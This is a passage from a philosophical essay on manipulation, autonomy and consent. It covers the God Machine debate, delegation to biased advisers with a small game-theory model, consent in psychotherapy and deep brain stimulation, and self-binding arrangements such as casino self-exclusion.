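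For most people, the God Machine would be like Black when Jones does what Black wants. It would never intervene in the mind of a woman who never seriously considers killing anybody. Harris still finds it horrific. He compares accepting it to selling oneself into slavery and argues that people would no longer learn from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from tax evasion, and that whatever a murderer learns from murder isn't worth the victim's life. *Moral Blindness*, a later response, restates Harris's view that being good means choosing for a reason not to do wrong, rather than merely happening to do no evil. This is a good objection to calling the machine's interventions moral improvement, but someone who refrains from murder because she thinks it wrong still does so for that reason, whether or not the machine is monitoring her.

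The machine affects an actual would-be murderer quite differently. Suppose a man has planned for months to kill his brother. He arrives at the house with a knife, and the machine makes him forget why he came. It has opposed his settled plan, and perhaps his values, by changing his mind without giving him a reason. He has plainly lost control over that decision. He may not be a better man, either. Even Persson and Savulescu, who modelled the machine on a brain mechanism, don't count that mechanism as moral enhancement, since it removes the ability to choose wrongly without improving anyone's motives.

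The case for stopping him is that it would save his brother's life, not that he would keep his autonomy. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes Savulescu and Persson's argument that the law already forbids serious crimes, that the machine would merely make them impossible, and that the absence of victims would outweigh any loss. They later add that a right to autonomy shouldn't extend to atrocities. Perhaps it shouldn't, but the man could lack the right to govern himself in this matter and still lose autonomy when the machine stops him. A controller can therefore be justified in opposing someone's plans even when doing so reduces his autonomy.

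### Power that nobody uses

Philip Pettit would object to the machine even on behalf of the woman who never feels its effects. He defends a "republican" idea of freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has unchecked power to interfere in a person's life. In his example, a master could thwart any of his slave's projects but happens to be kind and lets the slave do as he likes. Pettit thinks the slave is clearly not free, because he is still in the master's power.

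Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, applies this to the God Machine. The techniques that stop people from deciding to commit murder could also control their other motives. He therefore argues that the machine dominates everyone subject to it and, by taking away their freedom to do serious wrong, takes away their freedom altogether. By the same reasoning, the gambler is not free under the first secret helper, no matter how carefully the helper follows her wishes, because only his good nature makes him follow them.

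Persson and Savulescu's reply to Harris also works as a reply to Pettit. They argue that while the machine is idle, a person deliberates and acts on her own reasons, exactly as she would without it, so it makes none of her decisions. They also deny that people subject to the machine resemble slaves. People who live under the laws of a decent state give up some freedom but keep so much that nobody would call them slaves, and the machine rules out only a small number of terrible acts.

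The comparison with law suggests a test that Pettit could accept: whether people can challenge and change the machine's rules, as citizens can with the law. Harris asks who would regulate the machine, and Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review it regularly. The assembly could move borderline acts on or off the forbidden list. But other acts would be permanently on or off the list, and if members were about to vote to change that, the machine would alter their decision. Persson and Savulescu defend this by pointing out that democracies make terrible mistakes. Even so, an assembly is a poor check on a machine that can change its members' minds, at least on the subjects where people would most want a check.

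Sparrow's conclusion is still too strong if nobody could ever reprogram the machine. A computer that followed a fixed and public rule would limit its subjects much as a cliff limits a walker, and they would have no master who could turn against them. The machine is frightening mostly because of who might control it. Sparrow makes this point himself when he warns that an authoritarian government could use a reliable way of changing motives to make its citizens docile. He adds that a society with institutions strong enough to prevent such abuse might not need the technology.

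The claim that unused power doesn't affect people's reasons is also easiest to defend when they don't know about the power. A slave who knows he has a master will probably take care not to annoy him. If the gambler learned that her helper could change her mind whenever he liked, she might start choosing her friends, and even her thoughts, with him in mind, and he would then be influencing her without doing anything.

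When the power stays secret and unused, Pettit and his opponents are largely talking about different things. A tenant whose landlord could evict her tomorrow still decides how to spend this evening, but she has little security for long-term plans. In the same way, the gambler under an idle controller makes her own decisions for her own reasons but has no assurance that she will be able to go on doing so. Constitutively relational accounts of autonomy count that insecurity as itself a loss of autonomy. Other accounts can treat it as a serious risk to autonomy and a reason to limit the controller's power before he uses it.

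### Buss and Gibert on what is wrong with manipulation

Sarah Buss doubts an assumption behind these cases, that manipulation threatens autonomy when someone actually carries it out. She argued in 2005 that our obligations not to manipulate or deceive one another have "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides her argument into two parts. First, manipulators don't take away their victims' ability to choose, and usually rely on it. An account manager who exaggerates the gambler's chances needs her to decide to bet. Second, an autonomous person wouldn't rationally reject all manipulation, because it is everywhere in human life and often benign or even valuable. Buss's main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate, and may have to cultivate, with a good deal of manipulation.

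The first part shows that manipulated people still make choices, but not that they govern themselves in making them. One reply in the entry is that false beliefs and pressure can prevent people from achieving goals they have set for themselves, as when the betting firm falsified the gambler's losses. Buss's first argument is also weak against a controller who makes the decision himself, using the victim's brain.

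The second part is a good reason not to condemn every charming exaggeration. Two people on a first date may both hide their bad habits and laugh too loudly at each other's jokes, and neither would want a friend to stop it. But someone can reasonably accept such pretence from a suitor and reject it from a bookmaker. Those who link manipulation to lost autonomy can say that the kinds of manipulation an autonomous person would welcome are not wrongful.

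Sophie Gibert goes further. She says most philosophers hold some version of the "Reasoning View", on which manipulation is wrong because it impairs, circumvents or non-rationally influences the victim's practical reasoning. She rejects this for a "Reductive View", on which manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, specifically a right against interference. In her summary, which appears in Soziopolis' web listing of the journal issue, *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023), she leaves open whether such rights rest on people's capacity for autonomous action. But she denies that they are rights against being prevented from acting autonomously.

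Her argument relies on cases in which somebody makes another person's reasoning worse and, she thinks, does nothing wrong. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, a reply to Gibert, describes several of them:

- A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first, so that the ties will seem cheap afterwards.
- A basketball player taunts an opponent about playing safe, so that he takes foolish risks.
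- A lawyer chooses an expert witness partly because he is charismatic and a family man.
- A police negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by exploiting his fragile masculinity.

Parmer answers that manipulation can be wrong by default and still permissible in particular circumstances, just as locking someone up is wrong by default but permissible if he has taken hostages. Neither the arrest nor the negotiator's trick requires an apology. The practices in the other examples are more controversial than Gibert allows, since lawyers, negotiators and athletes argue about how far they may go. Where such tactics are permissible, the conventions of the activity can explain why. A boxer may knock his opponent out, but this doesn't show that knocking people out is acceptable in general.

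Gibert objects that players don't agree to every form of manipulation. A negotiator may flatter his opponent's ego but may not dredge up painful secrets to shame him into a bad deal. She thinks it mysterious that players should give up their protection against exactly the permissible forms and no others. Parmer replies that rights normally work this way. Inviting a guest into your house doesn't allow him to smash the furniture. The opponent whose secrets are dredged up can complain about the violation of his privacy, even if he can't complain about being manipulated as such.

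Parmer's best criticism concerns a woman called Molly, who wants to date Tom. She tells him truthfully that her friend Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping that Tom, who isn't tall, will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert agrees that Molly wrongs Tom and says she violates his right not to be misled. But without a general theory of rights, it is hard to see why people would have a right not to be misled but no right not to be manipulated.

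Gibert's view has an advantage in the case of the secret helper, however. The helper improves the gambler's reasoning, so he can't have wronged her by making it worse. A supporter of the Reasoning View could say instead that he circumvented her reasoning, but would then have to explain why this matters when the gambler ends up following her own judgement. It is simpler to say that he had no right to adjust her mind without permission. Douglas's right against mental interference would fill the gap in Gibert's theory here, though it would not protect Tom, because Molly influenced him by giving him something to think about.

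If a manipulator can wrong people without reducing their autonomy, the fact that he wronged them is weak evidence that they lost autonomy. How his aims affect their lives still needs to be examined separately.

### How much difference in aims delegation can bear

Most people who help us have aims that are close to ours but not identical. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, a paper about organisations that rely on AI for advice, cites Wouter Dessein's 2002 finding that delegation is efficient only if the delegate's preferences are close enough to those of the person delegating, whom economists call the principal.

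Suppose the gambler must decide each month how much of her pay to lock in a savings account. The right amount, θ, is equally likely to be anything from nothing to £1,000, so measured in thousands of pounds it is uniform on [0,1]. Only her sister, who does the household accounts, knows θ. If the gambler locks away *a*, her loss is (*a* − θ)², so a mistake of £200 is four times as bad as one of £100. Her sister is more cautious and always prefers that she lock away θ + *b*, where *b* > 0 is the sister's bias.

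If the gambler delegates the decision, her sister chooses θ + *b*, and the loss is *b*² every month. If she decides alone, her best guess is the middle of the range, £500, and her average loss is the average of (½ − θ)² over all the possible values of θ, which is 1/12. Delegating is therefore better when *b*² is less than 1/12, which means when her sister's bias is below about 0.289, or £289.

The gambler could also ask her sister for advice and keep the decision for herself. But if her sister's bias is £100 and the gambler believes whatever figure she gives, her sister will add £100 to the right amount. If the gambler learns to subtract £100, her sister has a reason to add more, so no exact figure remains credible. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that a rough answer can still be credible. Her sister can say truthfully whether the right amount is below or above £300, and the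 gambler will then lock away £150 or £650, the middle of the range. When the right amount is exactly £300, her sister would like £400, which is equally far from £150 and £650, so she has no reason to lie. The average loss is about 0.031, which is much lower than the loss from guessing but about three times the loss from delegating.

The table gives the average loss for other biases, using the most informative advice that would be credible in each case.

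| Sister's bias | Sister decides | Gambler asks, then decides | Gambler decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.083 |
| £100 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| £200 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| £270 | 0.073 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| £350 | 0.123 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Once the bias reaches £250, her sister can't credibly tell her anything useful, so asking is no better than guessing. Below that point, delegating is always better than asking. This is a simple case of Dessein's comparison. Delegating works better because a delegate with a modest bias makes a small, predictable mistake, while an adviser with the same bias has to withhold information that both of them would like to use. The gambler can do slightly better by limiting how much her sister may lock away. If the sister's bias is £100, a £900 limit reduces the average loss from 0.010 to about 0.009.

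These results depend on the gambler knowing how biased her sister is. If she thought the bias was £50 and it was really £350, she would hand over a decision she would have made better by guessing. A delegate with a hidden commercial aim, such as an assistant that earns commission, could exploit this mistake. Keeping the final say may not protect her either. Park mentions Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. If her sister chose the two options and described them, the gambler might approve one every month without deciding very much.

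The model measures only how far the result is from what the principal wants. The first secret helper wants exactly what the gambler wants, so he has a bias of zero and causes no loss, even though the gambler never asked him to do anything. The model also doesn't distinguish between a sister whom the gambler can dismiss next month and a master whom she can't.

The measure also treats the principal's aims as fixed, but a manipulator may change them. Suppose the gambler's sister, instead of locking away £100 too much, secretly makes the gambler as cautious as herself. The gambler now wants £100 more locked away than before, her sister locks it away, and the loss by the gambler's new standard is zero. The loss would also be zero if a controller made her want to bet as much as he wanted her to. Measuring the loss against her original aims would avoid this, but a therapist who had helped her to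 want something better would then count as having failed her.

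## Consent to being changed: psychotherapy and brain stimulation

A gambler who asks a therapist to help her stop wanting to bet is asking to change desires she might use to judge the result. So we can't tell whether the therapist has served her interests from her old desires alone or from her new ones alone.

The therapist is also a second agent who has deep access to the gambler's mind and changes her approach when it isn't working. If the gambler still keeps her autonomy, this must have something to do with the terms on which she gives the therapist this access.

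### Handing over part of one's life

People seldom think about their autonomy while they are exercising it. Lillehammer (2012), in *Autonomy, Value and the First Person*, gives the example of a man buying toothpaste, who is thinking about the toothpaste rather than his autonomy. Someone who sees him overpaying must consider his autonomy to decide how far she may interfere. The man is more likely to consider it when he doubts his judgement. He may leave the choice of a drug for an infection to a doctor, and if he has constant panic attacks he may hand over a range of decisions. Lillehammer suggests that someone who volunteers for extended psychiatric treatment may value autonomy highly even as he gives up control of part of his life.

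This is possible because "autonomy" can mean two things. Choice autonomy is having reasonable options and being free of coercion and manipulation. Agent autonomy is self-government. Lillehammer thinks that to have it, a person must at least reflect on her options and endorse some of them, make plans and carry them out, respond to minimally intelligible standards of argument, and see herself as one person living a certain kind of life. Small children have choice autonomy without agent autonomy. An adult can lose many of her choices and still govern herself, though not if she loses all of them.

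Suppose the gambler admits herself for a month to a clinic that takes away her phone and sets her bedtime. She has fewer choices, but she thought about the arrangement, agreed to it and can explain how it serves her plans. She is also still entitled to some things from the staff. Even when Lillehammer lets a doctor choose his drug, he expects to hear its pros and cons and not to have it forced on him.

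Illness can make such consent less reliable. Under the British legal test that Lillehammer cites, patients are competent if they can understand, retain and believe the relevant information, use it to reach a decision, and communicate that decision. Many people with a mental illness pass this test. But a competent patient may still agree to something she would refuse if she were fully governing herself, as the gambler might on the morning after losing the rent money.

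### Mele on bypassing

A patient may also agree to a treatment that doesn't engage her reason at all. Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) gives an account of when such treatment deprives her of autonomy. The first part of the book deals with self-control and the second with personal autonomy (Das, 2018, *A Critique of Alfred R Mele's Work on Autonomous Agents*).

Two characters from Mele's later work illustrate the idea. Chuck deliberately hardened his heart until he could kill people without qualms. Sally was kind until brainwashers gave her values like Chuck's overnight. According to *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, "bypassing views" hold that the two differ partly because Sally's new attitudes bypassed her capacities to control her mental life, whereas Chuck's did not.

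In *Autonomous Agents*, Mele argues that a person does not autonomously have a desire or value if all of the following are true:

1. She acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life.
2. As a result, she is practically unable to get rid of it, meaning that doing so isn't a real psychological option for her except in extraordinary circumstances.
3. She did not arrange the bypassing herself.
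4. She has never had other attitudes that would support her identifying with it, apart from ones that came from the same kind of bypassing.

Ordinary therapy doesn't bypass the gambler's capacities, because she examines her thoughts and decides what to make of them, but hypnosis might. Suppose she pays a hypnotist to make the sound of a roulette wheel disgust her, and it disgusts her for the rest of her life. She didn't acquire the disgust by reasoning and can't get rid of it that way, but she arranged it, so it doesn't count against her autonomy under Mele's conditions. This seems right, since she used her capacity for control when she went to the hypnotist, as Karl would in going to his therapist.

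Mele's conditions also fail to rule out the changes made by the secret helper, who strengthens the gambler's resolve without asking. The gambler already wanted to stop betting, which supports her identifying with the change. The conditions are only meant to be sufficient for lacking autonomy, so failing to meet them doesn't prove that she has it. But an objection to the helper must then rest on something else, such as his power over her or the lack of consent.

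The exemption for self-arranged changes depends on what counts as arranging a change. If the hypnotist removes her urge to bet and also gives her a craving for more hypnosis, she arranged the session but not the craving. If he lied about the likely effects, the change she got isn't the one she arranged. The exemption therefore works only if we can say what makes consent good enough.

### What protects a patient

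At its best, therapy protects the gambler in several ways. She says she wants to stop betting, and the therapist explains that they will write down the thoughts that come before each bet and compare them with her bank statements. The gambler can leave whenever she likes. Professional rules forbid the therapist to borrow her money, sleep with her or gossip about her. The therapist also hopes that the gambler won't need her by summer.

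If the gambler no longer sets the goal, the therapist decides what the treatment is for. The therapist might think that the gambler's real problem is her marriage and, without saying so, bring up the husband whenever the gambler is upset and listen most warmly when she complains about him. If the gambler then leaves him, she may be happier, but she never asked anyone to work on her marriage, so she did not delegate this change to the therapist. A therapist can still propose a new goal, and often should, because many patients arrive knowing only that they feel awful. If the therapist says that the marriage seems to be part of the trouble and asks whether they should discuss it, the gambler can say no.

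A patient with no understanding of the method may mistake her therapist's ideas for discoveries about herself. A therapist who is sure that gambling comes from childhood neglect may keep asking about neglect until the gambler starts to remember some. In an experiment published in 1995, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave adults a false account of getting lost in a shopping mall as children. About a quarter came to remember the event, at least partly. The experiment shows that a false memory can develop without drugs or threats, though it didn't measure how often suggestion misleads patients.

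The American Psychological Association's ethics code tells psychologists to explain the nature and expected course of therapy as early as feasible, and to give clients a chance to ask questions. This is harder than explaining an operation, because in the first week neither therapist nor client knows what they will be discussing in the twentieth. The therapist therefore has to ask for the gambler's consent again as the therapy changes direction. The gambler needs to know roughly what therapy might change, including how she feels about people she loves, and what else she could try. She doesn't need a full theory of why therapy works, which even experts don't agree on.

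Some techniques seem to work only if the patient doesn't understand them. A therapist might tell a stubborn man that he isn't ready to give up betting, hoping he will stop to prove her wrong. This would probably fail if she explained it. But a therapist who tells an insomniac to try to stay awake can explain that the effort to fall asleep is part of the problem, and the advice may still help. When an explanation really would ruin a technique, the therapist can ask in advance for permission to use techniques she will explain only afterwards. However, a patient who agrees to therapy in general has not agreed to a method he would reject if he knew about it.

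If the gambler can't leave, the therapy may continue long after she has stopped agreeing to it. A court might have made her choose between treatment and prison. Or she may be free to leave but dependent on the therapist, who has become the only person able to calm her and has encouraged her to think that her friends don't understand her. She has to be able to withdraw her consent in practice, and a therapist can protect that ability by encouraging her to keep her friends. Even then, leaving doesn't undo the changes therapy has already made. Once she has seen through an old excuse, for example, she can't easily go back to believing it.

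Professional limits matter most when a patient trusts her therapist too much to protect herself. English law addresses a similar problem with gifts and contracts through the doctrine of undue influence, which allows a court to set aside a transaction that one person obtained by abusing another's trust. In some relationships, including those of doctor and patient and of religious adviser and follower, courts presume that influence exists. If a gift in such a relationship is too large to explain by ordinary motives, the recipient must show that the giver acted freely, for example because she had independent advice.

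In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined a religious sisterhood, taken vows of poverty and obedience, and given it her property. Its rules forbade her to seek outside advice without the superior's permission. Although she had known what she was giving away, the Court of Appeal was concerned with how she had come to want to give it. It held that she could have recovered what remained if she had claimed it promptly after leaving, but most of the judges thought she had waited too long.

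The case suggests that someone can understand a decision and still make it under another person's power. But the doctrine deals mainly with transactions. A court might use it to return a house that the gambler signed over to her therapist, but couldn't use it to restore her old opinion of her husband. Professional rules have to apply earlier, by forbidding the loans, affairs and business deals that would give a therapist a reason to steer her.

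Restoring the patient's own capacities matters less to her autonomy than it first appears. Suppose the gambler can avoid betting only as long as she sees the therapist every Tuesday, and both expect this to continue for life. If she knows this and prefers it to betting, she is no less autonomous than a diabetic who needs insulin. Delegation requires only that she be able to take the task back, even if she never does. But she has nothing to fall back on if the therapist retires. A therapist paid by the session also has a reason to keep her in therapy, as does a company that charges monthly for a therapy chatbot. The American Psychological Association's code accordingly requires psychologists to end therapy when it becomes reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it.

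### Consent to electrodes

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes in the brain and connect them to a battery-powered stimulator under the skin. Doctors use it widely for Parkinson's disease, and *No going back?* (Pugh 2019) reports that researchers are also testing it for severe depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and anorexia. A patient may agree to it for good reasons, but the stimulation doesn't work through her reasoning.

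*Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* argues that stimulation could give people more control over compulsive desires, or weaken those desires enough for people to think before acting. Stimulation might also strengthen desires that people endorse but can't bring themselves to act on.

Stimulation can also reduce self-control. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* reports that some Parkinson's patients have become pathological gamblers while receiving stimulation. Another patient, a 64-year-old man, attacked hospital staff and his family on the second day after his operation, and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His doctors found that his aggression varied with the strength of the stimulation, and eventually controlled the aggression with an antipsychotic drug. A patient who understood and accepted such risks could still end up with less self-control,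 so valid consent doesn't guarantee that the treatment will preserve autonomy.

Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues (2004), in *Manipulation of mental competence*, describe a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease who had been receiving brain stimulation for three years. The stimulation had made him manic, with chaotic behaviour, delusions of grandeur and serious debts, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the current, his insight and judgement returned, but he could no longer get out of bed. No setting gave him both judgement and mobility, so he had to choose between them. Leentjens (2017) recalled that the range between too little stimulation and too much had shrunk as the disease progressed.

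The man could live in a nursing home with a clear mind if the stimulation was off, or on a psychiatric ward with reasonable movement if it was on. His doctors judged him competent when it was off, so they asked him to choose then. He chose the stimulation and entered the psychiatric hospital under a legal committal he had agreed to.

Philosophers interpret his choice differently. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, quotes Walter Glannon, who finds it paradoxical that an autonomous decision should deprive the man of his autonomy and his capacity to decide about later treatment. Felicitas Kraemer suggests that he may have felt more authentic when stimulated. Richter objects that this is speculation, because nobody reports him saying so and he may simply have wanted to walk.

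Glannon's paradox is easier to accept if we compare stimulation with a general anaesthetic. People can autonomously agree to become unconscious, but an anaesthetic wears off and they can then make decisions again. This man would stay manic as long as the current ran, and he couldn't competently ask anyone to stop it. In practice, he could revoke his decision only if his doctors were willing to turn the current off and ask him again, which made him much more dependent on them than the gambler is on her therapist.

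### Who should control the settings

A competent patient may still disagree with his doctors about the right setting. Lone Frank's *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, in Nautilus, describes a 33-year-old German with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. After a battery change, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of ten. At one volt, his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At four volts, his happiness was 10 and his anxiety was gone. At five, he called the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. They agreed on three volts, at which both were roughly normal.

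The next day he asked to be a "little happier" for the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, and the man went home with the stimulator set to three volts. He soon stopped coming for check-ups and disappeared. Synofzik and two colleagues published the case in 2012. They argued that doctors don't have to exceed established therapeutic levels just because a patient wants it, just as patients don't set their own pacemakers. They didn't think it was necessarily unethical to make someone happier this way, but they saw no evidence that it would benefit him enough to justify the considerable cost. Frank replies that few people understand heart rhythms, but everyone is an expert on their own mood.

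Her point has some force, especially as the man was at three volts and feeling fairly normal when he made his request. If he had asked at four volts, the euphoria could have caused the request. Still, Synofzik only declined to help him in one way, as a doctor may decline to prescribe a drug. He didn't take over any decision about how the man should live. The refusal was more serious than most only because the man couldn't adjust the device himself.

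Letting patients control their own stimulation can also be disastrous. Frank describes a 1986 report about an American woman with an electrode for chronic pain, who could stimulate herself whenever she liked and adjust the current. The stimulation gave her erotic pleasure, and she spent whole days on it. Over two years she neglected her family and her hygiene, developed an irregular heartbeat, and got an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. Nobody else was controlling her, and she could choose the setting at each moment, but she had little control over her life.

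A person can also operate a brain stimulator while somebody else controls what it does. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* discusses a 1963 experiment by Robert Heath's group at Tulane University. The researchers implanted electrodes in eight structures in a man's brain and labelled them "rewarding" or "aversive". They gave him a lever and a button to stimulate himself, but kept changing which electrodes these activated and how strong the stimulation was. The article treats this as a clear example of mind control.

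Most patients don't seem to want the controls as much as these cases might suggest. Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, interviewed 52 people with Parkinson's disease before surgery, and most of them again three and six months afterwards. The participants rated how much control they wanted over the settings and how much they had over their lives. Over time, they felt more in control of their lives but wanted less control of the stimulator, although the researchers had expected both to increase. The researchers analysed 39 people's interviews in detail, and the table shows how many of those people gave reasons for wanting each arrangement. The columns add up to more than 100 percent because many gave reasons for more than one.

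| Control the patient wanted | Before surgery | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary control | 48.7% | 51.2% | 30.8% |
| Control shared with the clinical team | 46.2% | 33.3% | 48.7% |
| None beyond turning it on and off | 53.8% | 59.0% | 76.9% |

One participant said "I don't want someone else having a remote telling me what to do", but others trusted the clinicians' expertise or worried about harming themselves. The more participants' sense of control over their lives increased, the more they tended to lose interest in controlling the device, although the correlation was only −0.31. The changes were unrelated to improvements in movement, so they don't simply reflect how well the surgery relieved symptoms.

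We should expect this if patients want to govern their own lives and the settings are only a means to that. But the participants could turn the device off and tell the team when something felt wrong. Most were also being treated for problems with movement, not for their moods or desires. Merner and colleagues mention a smaller study, by Eran Klein and others, of 15 people who had received stimulation for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Most of them didn't want sole or primary control either, and preferred to leave the settings to the clinical team.

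Newer devices can make some adjustments without the patient or the team, by reading signals from the brain and changing the stimulation in response. *Using brain-computer interfaces* reports that the people in Klein's study disagreed about such devices. Some expected to express themselves better, while others feared that the device would distort their sense of self or be held responsible for their actions.

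Early results for movement are encouraging. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* describes eight patients who tried self-adjusting and constant stimulation at home for two weeks each. Overall well-being was better with self-adjusting stimulation, and six patients chose to keep it. But the patients knew which kind they were getting, so their expectations may have affected their ratings, and only three of the eight showed a significant improvement individually.

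Changing a patient's mood may be different from treating a tremor. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 57 percent of the researchers interviewed raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control. One pointed out that a patient may regard a tremor as a malfunction but her mood as part of who she is. Richter imagines a woman with depression whose device registers her sadness at a funeral and treats it as a symptom. The device tracks her brain activity but not the occasion, so she may become cheerful without understanding why. Asking her before each adjustment would prevent this, but would be impractical if the device made several adjustments a day. With a device that stops epileptic seizures, there may be no time to ask the patient.

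Richter proposes that patients may delegate the choice of means to a device, and even some strategic decisions, if this preserves or increases their autonomy. That condition can't settle disputed cases, since people who disagree about a device usually disagree about what it does to autonomy. Richter's more useful and specific requirement is that when a device makes strategic decisions, the patient must be able to understand, assess, challenge or interrupt what it does. The woman at the funeral could then switch the device off for the afternoon, though she might not want to if it had already made her cheerful.

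### When treatment changes the judge

If a treatment changes what a person values, her later approval may be one of its effects. The philosopher Laurie Paul calls an experience "transformative" if it is radically new to someone and changes her fundamentally. Pugh thinks some brain treatments fit this description. A patient can't fully know beforehand what such a treatment will be like, and may afterwards judge it by values she didn't have when she agreed. This is especially likely in psychiatry, where treatment may be meant to change how a patient evaluates things.

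A patient's approval after treatment is weaker evidence of a good result if she would probably have approved of a bad one too. Suppose that half of all patients end up with a change that suits their earlier values. If 90 percent of these patients approve afterwards, and only 20 percent of the other patients do, one patient's approval raises the chance that the change suited her earlier values from 50 percent to about 82 percent. If the treatment also makes people so contented that 80 percent of the other patients approve, her approval raises the chance only to about 53 percent. If it made everyone approve, the chance would stay at 50 percent.

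Consent given beforehand avoids this problem because the treatment can't have produced it. But the patient gives it without knowing what the change is like, and her illness may influence it. It also doesn't justify continuing the treatment regardless of its effects. If she agrees to an implant and later hates what it does to her, her consent entitled the surgeons to operate, but it doesn't establish that the stimulation should continue.

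Later approval is sometimes good evidence even without earlier consent. When a surgeon sets an unconscious woman's broken leg and she thanks him the next day, we have no reason to suspect that the operation itself made her approve of it. By contrast, the secret controller who makes the gambler content to bet has changed the attitude that would have led her to object.

Approval both before and after treatment is better than either alone, because the treatment didn't influence the first and experience informs the second. But the patient may have approved of two different things. Suppose she agrees to feel calmer, and the treatment makes her calmer but also indifferent to her sister. Afterwards she says she is happy with both changes. Her earlier consent covered only the calm, and she may accept the indifference because she no longer cares about her sister. Approval before and after is therefore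 enough only if both apply to the change that actually happened.

Doctors can test a patient's later approval of stimulation in a way that most treatments don't allow, because they can turn it off and ask her again. Pugh distinguishes temporary changes from those that are reversible in a "full-blooded" sense, meaning that someone can control when they end. A cold is temporary, but nobody can choose when it ends. Many short-term effects of stimulation are reversible in the stronger sense. The patient can learn what the changed state is like, return to her previous state, and then decide. The man with Parkinson's disease had experienced both mania and immobility before he chose between them.

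Critics reply that stimulation isn't fully reversible. Inserting the electrodes can damage brain tissue, and some benefits have persisted after the current was turned off in patients who had received it for more than four and a half years. Two patients developed epilepsy after stimulation for chronic pain. Pugh accepts that some effects are permanent, but argues that many important effects depend on the current in the short term. Patients therefore have time to find out whether they like the treatment before some of its lasting effects set in.

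However, a short trial may not show them what they need to know. Frank describes the first patient whom the neurologist Helen Mayberg treated for depression in this way, in 2003. The patient felt a sudden lightness, like noticing the first signs of spring, which vanished as soon as the current stopped. But lasting improvement in Mayberg's patients came gradually, over months, and without euphoria. Someone who approved of the sudden lift would not yet have experienced the lasting change.

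Patients aren't neutral judges with the current off either. The man with Parkinson's disease could reason better without stimulation, so there was good reason to ask him then. A woman with severe depression might reason worse without it, and refuse treatment because she felt she deserved to suffer. If patients approve in both states, we can be fairly confident in their consent. If their answers differ, how well they can weigh the decision in each state is a better guide than which state came first.

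Richter considers whether patients should leave instructions in advance in case their personality changes. He thinks such instructions could help if a patient became untreatably manic. But if a patient could still make decisions after her personality changed, he thinks removing the stimulation device against her will would be too intrusive, even if she had asked for this beforehand. This is plausible, since otherwise what she predicted beforehand would always override what she wants now that she knows what the change is like. But it also means that she could keep the device because the treatment itself made her want to.

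Psychotherapy can't be switched off, so the gambler can't return to her old outlook for an afternoon and compare. It usually works slowly, which gives her many chances to object. But she might approve of each small change by standards that the previous one had already shifted, and after two years hold opinions that would have horrified her at the start. She could guard against this by writing down in the first week what she wants from therapy and which relationships she would hate to lose, and giving a copy to her sister. She may later have good reasons to disagree with what she wrote, but she won't be able to assume she always felt this way.

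## Binding oneself and submitting to another's authority

The note that the gambler writes in her first week of therapy can remind her of her earlier wishes but can't make her follow them. Suppose that on the 1st she gives her sister her bank card and tells her not to return it until the end of the month, even if she asks for it. On the 20th the gambler demands it back, and her sister refuses. Her sister is now acting against what the gambler wants, as the secret controller does, but she is doing so because the gambler told her to.

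This relies more heavily on consent than therapy does. The gambler can leave therapy as soon as she stops agreeing to it, whereas her sister is acting on permission that the gambler is openly trying to withdraw.

### Ulysses and the casino ban

The classic example is Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin) at the mast. The Sirens' singing lures sailors to their deaths, and he wants to hear it and survive. As *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* retells the story, he has himself tied up and orders his sailors to put beeswax in their own ears and ignore his pleas until the ship has passed the Sirens' shores.

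Ulysses authorises the restraint while he can still think clearly. His crew enforce it, and the song can't tempt them because they can't hear it. Nothing he says near the Sirens counts as a change of mind. The restraint ends at a definite place, where he resumes command. The plan works well because the danger is brief and everyone knows where it is.

Hall and colleagues describe a modern version in which some larger casinos let people who gamble too much have themselves banned. The gambler authorises the ban, and the casino's security staff turn her away even if she comes back and pleads, although the casino would normally profit from letting her in. But the urge to bet has no definite end and may return for years, and she may also change her mind for good reasons. After three years without a bet, she might want to go to a friend's wedding party in the casino's restaurant. The ban would be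 useless if the staff gave in to every request, but she needs some way to correct a mistake.

A delay can help separate requests that come from a craving from those that reflect a settled change of mind. Suppose the gambler craves a bet on one day in five, and whether she craves one today has no bearing on whether she will in a month. If the casino lifts the ban only when she repeats her request after a month, a request that came from a craving has a 20 percent chance of succeeding. If she must repeat it twice, a month apart, the chance falls to 4 percent. If she had settled on changing her mind, she would repeat the request both times. Real cravings tend to come in runs, so the delays would screen out fewer of them than this, but they would still let her change her mind without giving in to every urge.

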